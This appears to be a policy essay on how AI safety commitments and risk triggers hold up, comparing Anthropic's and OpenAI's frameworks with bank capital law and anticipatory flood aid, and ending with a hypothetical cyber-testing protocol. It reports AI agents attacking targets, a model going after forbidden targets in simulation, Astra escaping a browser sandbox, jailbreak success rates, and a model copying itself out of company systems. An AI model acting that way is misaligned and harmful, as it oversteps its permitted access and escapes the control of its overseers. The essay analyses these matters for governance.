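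That would shorten the decision stage, but courts can act only after somebody has detected the harm and worked out who caused it. Hugging Face didn't know whom to blame, and Services Australia didn't know it had been a victim until OpenAI wrote to it. Australian police had not opened an investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law. Thinkable Review would accept new laws to fill such gaps.

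Relying on incidents also means relying on the small ones to come first. Suppose minor incidents that reveal a weakness happen m times a year on average, catastrophes from the same weakness happen s times a year, and a response takes L years. If the events are independent and the rates stay constant, the chance that a minor incident comes first and leaves enough time to respond is

m/(m + s) × e^(−s·L).

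With one minor incident a year, one catastrophe every ten years and a one-year response, the chance that governments finish responding to a warning before a catastrophe is about 82 percent. With a five-year response, it falls to about 55 percent. If a danger has no minor version, the rate of minor incidents, m, is zero, and so is the chance. An engineered pandemic may be such a danger, because a failed attempt to make the pathogen could easily go unnoticed. The formula is probably too optimistic even for hacking, since rising capabilities would make catastrophes more frequent while governments were still preparing.

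Incidents can also direct attention to the wrong issues. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, treats press reports of incidents as an early signal of which issues will reach the political agenda, but not as a complete measure of harm. Attention may fade too. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor, and after more than 100 notifications, the next one may get little press coverage.

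Xavier proposes that public bodies decide in advance how to respond to incidents. If a certain pattern of incidents or misuse appeared, stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension would start automatically. The public bodies would also review their rules every three or six months, taking near misses into account, because a rule written once soon falls behind the technology. Xavier has not tested the framework. It could cut the decision stage to almost nothing, as long as the public bodies followed their own rules.

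## Whether commitments hold once a threshold is crossed

An organization that writes a rule for itself may have good reasons to drop it when it applies. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem, which economists call time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want people to live on a flood plain and so announces that it won't build flood defences there. People know the government will build the defences once the houses exist, so they build the houses anyway. Building defences then becomes the best policy, even though the river and the government's aims haven't changed.

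Suppose an AI developer promises to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. The promise earns trust from staff, customers and officials, which the company values at 8. Later, a model crosses the threshold. Pausing would now cost the company 10 in lost business. Because a rival is going ahead anyway, a pause would reduce the danger only a little, and the company values that reduction at 4.

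Making the promise and keeping it is worth 8 + 4 − 10 = 2 over both steps, which is better than never promising. But by the second step the company already has the 8, and keeping the promise would add 4 − 10 = −6, so it breaks the promise. If staff and officials foresee this, they won't trust the promise, and the company gets nothing, whereas it would have gotten 2 if it had been unable to break the promise.

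The company would keep the promise if the fines or lost trust from breaking it came to more than 6. It would also do so if the rival paused too, because a joint pause would prevent much more of the danger. If the company valued that at 12, pausing would leave it 2 better off. A government that has promised to halt dangerous releases faces the same calculation when a rival country carries on.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

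The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if a model needed the ASL-3 protections and Anthropic couldn't provide them at once, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures were available, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, if the concern was theft, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security protections were ready.

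A footnote to the pledge allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and thereby put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. So the company never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, but pausing was the default.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, reversed that order on 24 February. The safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry needs are now recommendations, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to publish risk reports on its models every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but these are "not hard commitments".

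Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that reaches the company's threshold for doubling the pace of AI research. The table also includes the situation these promises don't cover.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
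| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A close competitor is careless | Not applicable | No delay |

Anthropic wrote that a race with careless competitors had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy also shifts the burden of proof. Before, Anthropic had to add safeguards whenever it couldn't show that a model was well below a threshold. Now it has to delay only when it has good evidence about other companies' safety, so it doesn't have to delay if a secretive rival reveals too little to judge. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of supplying convincing evidence of its safety, all five would do so only about a third of the time.

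This makes it less important whether Anthropic's AI has doubled the pace of its research. Even if Cotra is right that the company has crossed that threshold, the policy requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are demonstrably careful. Otherwise, the main consequence is an outside review of its risk report, which happens only if the public version leaves out important information.

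### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models pass most quick biology tests without being clearly dangerous, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness instead. Some of the later safeguards were more than any single company could achieve, and RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible" without government help. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

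The case against Anthropic is that a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company that made it. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and people gave it credit for the pledge because keeping it might one day hurt the company. By its own account, it dropped the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen. Kydland and Prescott's work would lead us to expect this.

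But Anthropic made the change partly because it had expected governments to step in, and the federal government didn't. Revising a plan because a forecast failed isn't time inconsistency. Announcing the revision early was also more honest than keeping the pledge on paper and finding a way around it later. However, the effect is much the same for anyone who had counted on Anthropic to stop.

### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

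OpenAI had made a seemingly firmer promise. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

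In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, had performed so strongly in preliminary tests that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level. During one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in a browser component and used them in an attack. In other tests, it broke out of a hardened browser's protected environment and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

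The same post declared the safeguards good enough for release. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's other defences, including classifiers that block dangerous requests and closer monitoring of risky accounts. In a simulation based on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none.

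AFP reported that OpenAI began the release on 3 September under the name GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

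### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On a favourable reading, the promise was meant to stop anyone developing or releasing such a model without adequate protection, and OpenAI did what that required. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while the evidence was uncertain, strengthened its safeguards, and released the model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. It could also have avoided the designation by arguing that Astra didn't meet such a demanding definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high".

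The unfavourable reading focuses on the word "halt". After its two-week pause in some training, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not halt after the designation, because it announced at the same time that the safeguards were sufficient. *Path to Astra* describes those safeguards in some detail but gives no standard that an outsider could use to check them. The 2025 critique made a similar complaint about the safeguards for the lower "High" level, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

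On balance, OpenAI met its condition for release by its own judgement, but it didn't carry out the halt that most readers of the framework would have expected. That isn't enough to call it a breach, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could do that privately in a single day, so outsiders can't tell whether it resumed work too early. Stelling and colleagues had found this vagueness in the companies' frameworks a year earlier.

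The weeks of delay show that a leading company will sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons, even while competing with others. But OpenAI had just traced an attack on another company to its own agents, so releasing a model that was better at hacking too soon would have put OpenAI itself at risk. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

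### A trigger written into law

American bank supervisors are also tempted to delay a painful response. Closing a troubled bank is unpopular, and the bank may recover with more time. After the savings and loan crisis, critics faulted supervisors for acting too late. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a law that bases supervisors' duties on a bank's capital, roughly the value of what it owns minus what it owes.

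Supervisors sort banks into five categories according to several capital ratios, and the weakest ratio can decide the category. A bank whose capital is 9 percent of its risk-weighted assets still counts as undercapitalized if its capital is only 3.5 percent of its total assets. It must then submit a plan to restore its capital, and supervisors must impose harsher measures if the ratios keep falling. Once the bank's tangible equity, a narrow measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of its assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days.

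The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how capital thresholds for banks worked during the financial crisis in *Bank Regulation* (2011). It counted 569 banks that fell below the thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
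| Dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and out of trouble | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as those at the 25 banks that failed without first crossing a threshold.

This record may understate how well the law worked, because banks that raised capital early to stay above the thresholds aren't among the 569. Supervisors told GAO that the law encouraged banks to raise capital. They also argued that it wasn't designed for such a sudden downturn. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed after being undercapitalized for two quarters or less.

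The main problem was using capital as the indicator. A bank's loans, earnings or management usually deteriorate first, because capital falls only when the bank records its losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 92, so its capital is 8. Many of its loans go bad, and it eventually records a loss of 7. Its capital is now about 1 percent of its assets, so supervisors close it. If they can sell the remaining assets only at a 5 percent discount, they raise about 88, and the insurance fund has to cover nearly 4 even though the supervisors obeyed the law.

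Supervisors often had earlier signs. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But the law didn't require supervisors to act on it, and in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last days before the bank failed or its capital crossed a threshold. So leaving the early response to their discretion didn't work well either.

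In 1991 GAO found that a bank's capital typically fell after its other problems had appeared, and that supervisors should have been tougher in 37 of the 72 cases it sampled. GAO's *Bank Supervision* proposed tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. In 2007 GAO found that supervisors generally followed the law Congress had passed, but that capital was still a late indicator. Supervisors raised the required capital ratios after the financial crisis, but the follow-up notes to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) show that by June 2015 they had not added a trigger based on anything other than capital.

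Supervisors also kept some room for delay. American Banker cites an analysis in which 66 percent of the banks that failed in 2011 had been "significantly undercapitalized" for at least six months, up from 29 percent the year before. One bank in Georgia stayed open for 13 months after reaching that category. The 90-day limit applies only to the next category down.

An AI capability test can warn of a danger before any harm occurs, but the company can dispute what the result means, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. Bank capital is easier to agree on because banks must report it in a standard form. A legislature that wanted an AI trigger nobody could dispute might choose deaths or confirmed attacks, but it would then repeat the mistake of 1991, because those triggers are met only after the harm has occurred.

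### What makes a commitment bind

The table compares the commitments on four points that affect whether they hold.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI | Bank law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Chief executive and scaling officer | The same, plus the board and a trust if the argument rests largely on rivals' risks | Company leaders, on advice from an internal group | Government supervisors |
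| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the trust | The same | OpenAI | Congress, and supervisors for the ratios |
| Main cost of a breach | Lost trust | Lost trust | Lost trust | Supervisors break the law |
| If a rival goes ahead | May lower safeguards | Usually no duty to delay | May adjust safeguards, on conditions | Every bank is under the same law |

Outside judges would have less reason than the company to resolve every doubt in favour of going ahead, though they wouldn't make an ambiguous test result clearer. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April 2026 with version 3.2 of its policy. It let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also advises on changes to the policy, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the reviewers can only publish their opinion, and the company still decides whether to proceed.

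The power to amend matters even more, because a company can change a commitment instead of breaking it. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, its fourth amendment since February. Amendments can strengthen a policy, as the one in April did. But in May 2025, the month it first put its ASL-3 protections into effect, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Its stated reason was that stolen weights weren't the main route to the harms in question, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to know whether that analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

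Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect. A better rule would let companies tighten a commitment at once but require several months' notice and an outsider's consent to loosen one. But companies might promise less if they couldn't easily retreat, and a badly chosen threshold would last longer because it would be hard to change, as happened with the bank law's reliance on capital.

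The main penalty for breaching a voluntary framework is damage to the company's reputation. California's SB 53 adds a fine of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own published framework, but the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The fine is also small compared with the revenue a company could lose by pausing. If a company with revenue of $20 billion a year lost 5 percent of it during a pause, it would lose about $2.7 million a day, so the maximum fine would equal about nine hours of lost revenue.

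Competition gives companies their most respectable excuse for going ahead after crossing a threshold. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

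Bank law applies the same thresholds to every insured bank, so a bank can't argue that its competitors are free to ignore them. A national AI law could do the same for domestic developers, but it wouldn't cover foreign ones. A government that feared losing to another country would have the same reason to amend its law that Anthropic had to amend its policy.

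## How policy should respond once an indicator resolves

Most of the American banks that failed had been on a watch list, but nothing obliged supervisors to act on it. Governments that monitor AI could easily end up in the same position. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that, well before a model crosses a threshold, states need to know who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise.

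A response rule should settle six things in advance:

- who declares that the indicator has resolved;
- how strong the evidence must be;
- what happens if nobody makes a decision;
- how long the measure lasts;
- who can override it;
- what ends it early.

Anyone who stands to lose from the response shouldn't be the one who declares the indicator resolved. That rules out the developer, and probably the minister who would have to defend the measure. For flash floods in Bangladesh, a technical working group makes that declaration. The UN's World Food Programme (2026) reports that a flood bulletin on 28 April showed one river station above its danger level. The group confirmed the same day that this met the trigger, and several aid organizations then acted. But the fields were already under water, so the quick declaration couldn't make up for the late indicator.

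The default response to a resolved indicator matters because officials who are busy or divided tend to do nothing. If a measure takes effect only when officials approve it, opponents can block it by delaying the decision. An expiry date makes a default of acting easier to accept, because policymakers can then undo more of the harm from a mistaken measure.

### Automatic action, act or explain, and advice

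A government can make the response automatic, require officials to act or publish their reasons by a deadline, or just ask for advice.

| Rule | After a false alarm | After a missed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | The measure starts anyway and lasts until it expires or someone shows that the reading was wrong | Nothing starts, unless actual harm is also a trigger |
| Act or explain | Officials can reject the measure if they find the error before the deadline | Nobody has to decide, unless officials or outside experts can start the clock themselves |
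| Advice only | Officials can ignore the warning, but may trust the next one less | Advisers can still speak up on their own judgement, but nobody has to act |

It makes sense to automate steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as warning hospitals or keeping a model in testing for another two weeks. A person should decide whether to impose a restriction that could cost a developer a lot of money, because a test result may be wrong in ways nobody foresaw. Advice is enough when an indicator is too crude to justify either an automatic step or a restriction.

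### Aid that arrives before the disaster

Humanitarian agencies have a lot of experience with automatic responses. Their approach, called anticipatory action, is to agree before a disaster on which forecast will trigger a response, what they will do and how it will be funded. In 2024 they activated such plans 121 times and reached more than 17 million people, according to CARE (2026).

The UN humanitarian office's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) for cyclones in Bangladesh sets aside about $8 million. If a forecast meets the readiness criteria three to five days before landfall, a UN emergency fund pays out its $4 million share, but aid agencies may spend it only on preparations. Once a forecast meets the action trigger, they can start the rest of the planned work without further approval. If forecasts never meet the triggers but the cyclone still does severe damage, the agencies may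 spend all the money afterwards.

A similar plan for floods had its first test in 2020. Under Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh*, preparations would start when forecasts showed, ten days ahead, a more than 50 percent chance of a flow that the Jamuna river reaches about once in five years. Because officials had completed all approvals beforehand, the fund released money within hours of the trigger, and agencies helped about 220,000 people within five days (Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*).

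In *The importance of being early*, Pople, Hill and colleagues found that cash sent five days before the flood peak reduced asset losses and still improved people's welfare three months later. But they compared recipients with households that got no cash, so the benefit could have come from the money as much as from its timing.

To isolate the effect of timing, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Action for Floods*, randomly assigned 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive the same sum either within days of a flood's peak or at least a month after it. Soon after the flood, households that already had the money scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of food consumption and showed fewer signs of depression. These differences largely disappeared once the other households were paid, so early cash spared people some weeks of hardship but had little lasting effect. The trial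 provides no evidence on the cost of false alarms, because the floods occurred in both countries.

Acting early does more when people can use the time to prevent a permanent loss. In Mongolia, cash and veterinary kits ahead of extreme winters helped herders keep their animals alive, according to Anticipation Hub's *Acting early, but to what end*, a review by two staff members of the aid organization Mercy Corps. Cash given after the winter can buy food but can't bring back animals that have died. Other early interventions seem to have achieved little. Feinstein International Center's *Why anticipatory action in Mozambique had no statistical impact* reports that 855 people who received household goods in a 2022 storm did no better on health or asset losses than people who received nothing, though a modest benefit could have gone undetected in a group that small.

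Automatic payment is easy to defend because a family that receives $41 before a predicted flood still benefits if the flood never comes. Restricting an AI model has no such benefit if the danger turns out not to be real. *Anticipatory action* (Chaves-Gonzalez, Milano and colleagues, 2022) recommends choosing activities that are cheap or that are useful even if the disaster doesn't happen. For AI, fixing known software flaws and testing hospital backups would qualify.

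Someone also needs the authority to act outside formal triggers. When severe floods hit Pakistan in September 2025, the Red Crescent's existing plan did not activate, partly because much of the damage came from cloudbursts outside the areas it covered. River forecasts had met the triggers of a newer plan in late August, but that plan still lacked its final signature, so German donors had to pay instead. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025), from the international Red Cross federation, recommends specifying who may activate a plan when its formal trigger hasn't been met.

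### A bank rule that leaves the decision to people

Bank regulators use a form of act or explain for the countercyclical buffer, the extra capital they can require during credit booms. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) gives them a formula based on how far the ratio of lending to GDP is above its long-term trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend, then rises linearly to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points above. At 6 points above trend, the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent.

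The authority publishes this figure and explains its decision, but doesn't have to follow the formula. The committee had good reason to leave room for judgement, because a fall in GDP alone can raise lending as a share of GDP. An AI test score can also mislead if the model has found the answers.

But officials can easily end up relying on their own judgement instead of the guide. *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, by Döme and Sigmund, studied decisions across Europe and found that authorities followed neither the Basel formula nor the other variables that the EU's systemic risk board recommends. The authorities' decisions may still have been sound. For AI, a duty to explain would be safer if the measure took effect whenever officials missed the deadline.

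The timing should also be the opposite of that for bank capital buffers. Regulators announce an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, because banks need time to raise capital, but let reductions take effect immediately. An AI restriction can start immediately, but lifting it should require separate evidence that the danger has passed. The European Systemic Risk Board gives separate guidance on which variables justify building up the buffer and which justify releasing it (ESRB, 2024).

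### Signposts and triggers in flood planning

Flood planners can't wait for certainty about sea levels, but they don't want to build for the worst case now. Under an approach called adaptive pathways, they take steps they are unlikely to regret, keep larger options open and monitor signposts such as the sea level. RescueME's *Transformative Pathway Monitoring*, a guide to the method, distinguishes signals, which give early warning, from triggers, which mark when planners must act to avoid failure.

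Suppose a sea wall protects a town until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and a replacement takes five years to design and 15 to build. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, design has to start when the rise reaches 30 centimetres and construction when it reaches 35. At 30, the town pays for the design and keeps the land free, but doesn't start building. If the rise then slows, the town has lost only the cost of the design.

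AI policy could separate preparation from restriction in the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes a related proposal that staff on a government-led project be required to report a capability at a level below the one where the risk becomes unacceptable. In *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019) stress that adaptive policies depend on people taking the planned actions as well as on detecting the change.

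### When the indicator doesn't fire

An indicator that hasn't fired by its date is evidence of safety only to the extent that the test would have found the danger. Suppose officials saw a 60 percent chance that models would gain a dangerous ability within a year, and the year has passed without an alarm. If the test detects 80 percent of real cases and never gives false alarms, the chance that the ability is already there falls to

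0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 23 percent.

If the test detects only half of real cases, a negative result lowers the chance of a real case only from 60 to 43 percent. If nobody ran the test, the chance remains 60 percent, so a missing test should never count as an indicator that didn't fire.

At 23 percent, a government could reasonably postpone expensive purchases while keeping its plans and trained staff. The government shouldn't let the indicator lapse just because a date has passed. The UN's emergency fund initially endorses its plans for two years, according to CERF (2024). An AI indicator could have a similar term. Officials would then have to renew, revise or drop it when the term ended, and give their reasons.

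### When the result is unclear

In December 2020 the Mozambique Red Cross had to decide whether to act on Storm Chalane. Its plan called for action if winds were forecast to reach 120 kilometres per hour at landfall, and the forecast was 117. The national weather service warned that the storm could strengthen quickly, so the Red Cross and its partners activated the plan. Chalane did less damage than expected. But when a cyclone threatened the same districts weeks later, the 1,500 households they had helped could reinforce their homes again and treat their water. Anticipation Hub's *The aftermath of anticipatory humanitarian actions taken for severe tropical storm ‘Chalane’* concludes that the activation was worthwhile, though two people from the organizations involved wrote it.

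A sensible response to a result near a threshold is to take the easiest steps at once and set a deadline for better evidence. Repeating a test helps when the measured value is in doubt, but not when an event fits none of the categories. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but fails to improve itself. The companies' frameworks have no explicit trigger for this, so someone needs the authority to treat such an event as if it had met a trigger.

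### When no harm follows

Thompson and Gibbins (2026) distinguish forecasts with the wrong probability from forecasts with the right probability where the less likely outcome occurred. A single false alarm rarely shows which kind of forecast it came from. In the Red Cross pilot, the expected disaster followed three of the first five activations. If each trigger meant a 50 percent chance of disaster, five activations would produce two or more false alarms 81 percent of the time. If each meant a 90 percent chance, this would happen only 8 percent of the time, so the triggers would need checking.

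When an indicator signals danger but no harm follows, officials have to ask why. If the safeguards stopped attacks, there is no reason to drop them. If the model was dangerous but nobody tried to misuse it, officials should lower their estimate of the number of attackers, not of what the model can do. They should drop the safeguards and repair the test only if the reading was wrong.

Policymakers should publish an explanation when an alarm turns out to be false. *False alarms and near misses* (2023) notes that people who respond to a false alarm can feel foolish for having believed it. They may be slower to respond next time.

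### A worked protocol for an AI cyber indicator

In a hypothetical country, a regulator can restrict AI models and a public testing institute has access to them before release. The institute gives each new model 40 attempts to break into simulated networks with active defenders. All the numbers here are invented.

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who declares | The testing institute |
| Preparation level | 8 successes in 40 attempts |
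| Action level | 20 successes in 40, or a confirmed real attack of the same kind |
| Unclear result | After 16 to 19 successes, a second team makes 40 more attempts. A total of 40 in 80 reaches the action level |
| Decision clock | The regulator has 14 days to adopt the measure, change it, or reject it with published reasons |
| During the clock or a repeat test | The developer can't widen access to the model |
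| Default | The measure takes effect if the regulator hasn't decided by day 14 |
| Measure | Only vetted defenders can use the model's advanced hacking abilities |
| Expiry | 90 days, unless the regulator renews the measure on new evidence |
| Override | The head of government can suspend the measure but must give parliament written reasons |
| Stand-down test | The measure ends early if a corrected and repeated test totals fewer than 40 successes in 80, or if testers fail in all of 60 attempts to get past the safeguards |

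The repeat matters because chance can affect the result of 40 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 35 percent would reach the action level about 4 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 60 percent would miss it about 7 percent of the time.

In January, a model succeeds 10 times and reaches the preparation level. The regulator drafts the order and names the officials who will handle it, the developer sets up a way to vet defenders, and hospitals list the systems they have exposed to the internet. These preparations take two months. In April, a new model succeeds 26 times. The institute declares that the model has reached the action level, and that day counts as day 0.

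**If the warning is true,** a second team repeats the test on networks the model hasn't seen and records 24 successes by day 9. The regulator adopts the measure on day 10. Defenders use the model to find flaws, and software companies fix them. On day 60, criminals attack hospitals with a foreign model of similar ability. The measure couldn't have prevented the attacks, but it has given defenders a 50-day head start, and hospitals that installed the fixes keep running. Without the preparation in January, the measure would have started only around the time of the attacks.

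Shortly before the measure expires on day 100, testers get past the safeguards in 6 of 60 attempts, so the regulator renews it. On day 150 all 60 attempts fail, and the measure ends. The true success rate could still be almost 5 percent, so the institute keeps testing.

**If it is a false alarm,** the early steps are the same, but the second team isn't ready in time and the regulator's officials can't agree, so the measure takes effect by default on day 14. On day 30 the second team discovers that 17 of the 26 successes used a password the simulation's builders had left in by mistake. That leaves 9 real successes, and the team's own repeat produces 8. The total is 17 in 80, so the measure ends on day 31. Access to the model has been limited for 31 days. Without a stand-down test, it would have been limited for 104. Preparation continues because both results still reach the lower level.

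A fully automatic rule would have started the measure on day 0 in both cases. That would have gained little in the true case, because the developer already couldn't widen access. An advisory rule would have spared the developer the 31 days, but the head start in the true case would have depended on officials taking the advice.

### Changing the threshold afterwards

After a false alarm, the developer will probably ask for a higher action level, say 28 successes. Some changes are justified. The Climate Centre's *Future-fit anticipatory action* recommends triggers that can adjust as risks change, and Bommasani and colleagues want the same for AI thresholds. OCHA published its revised *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) for monsoon floods in Bangladesh after activations in 2020 and 2024, so anyone can see when the rules changed.

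Chaves-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest two practices that make it harder to change a trigger without explanation. First, the people who set the trigger write down their assumptions and which kind of error they would rather avoid. Second, they review after each season whether acting or not acting was the right decision. An official who later wants a higher threshold then has to say which assumption was wrong.

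AI regulators should go further and bar any change while a decision clock is running or a measure is in force. They should also apply each proposed threshold to all past results and publish the comparison. Suppose the institute has by then tested six models, with 2, 5, 10, 14, 22 and 26 successes, and only the result of 26 came from the faulty simulation. Raising the action level to 28 would erase both the false alarm at 26 and the real one at 22, while correcting the simulation would remove only the false alarm.
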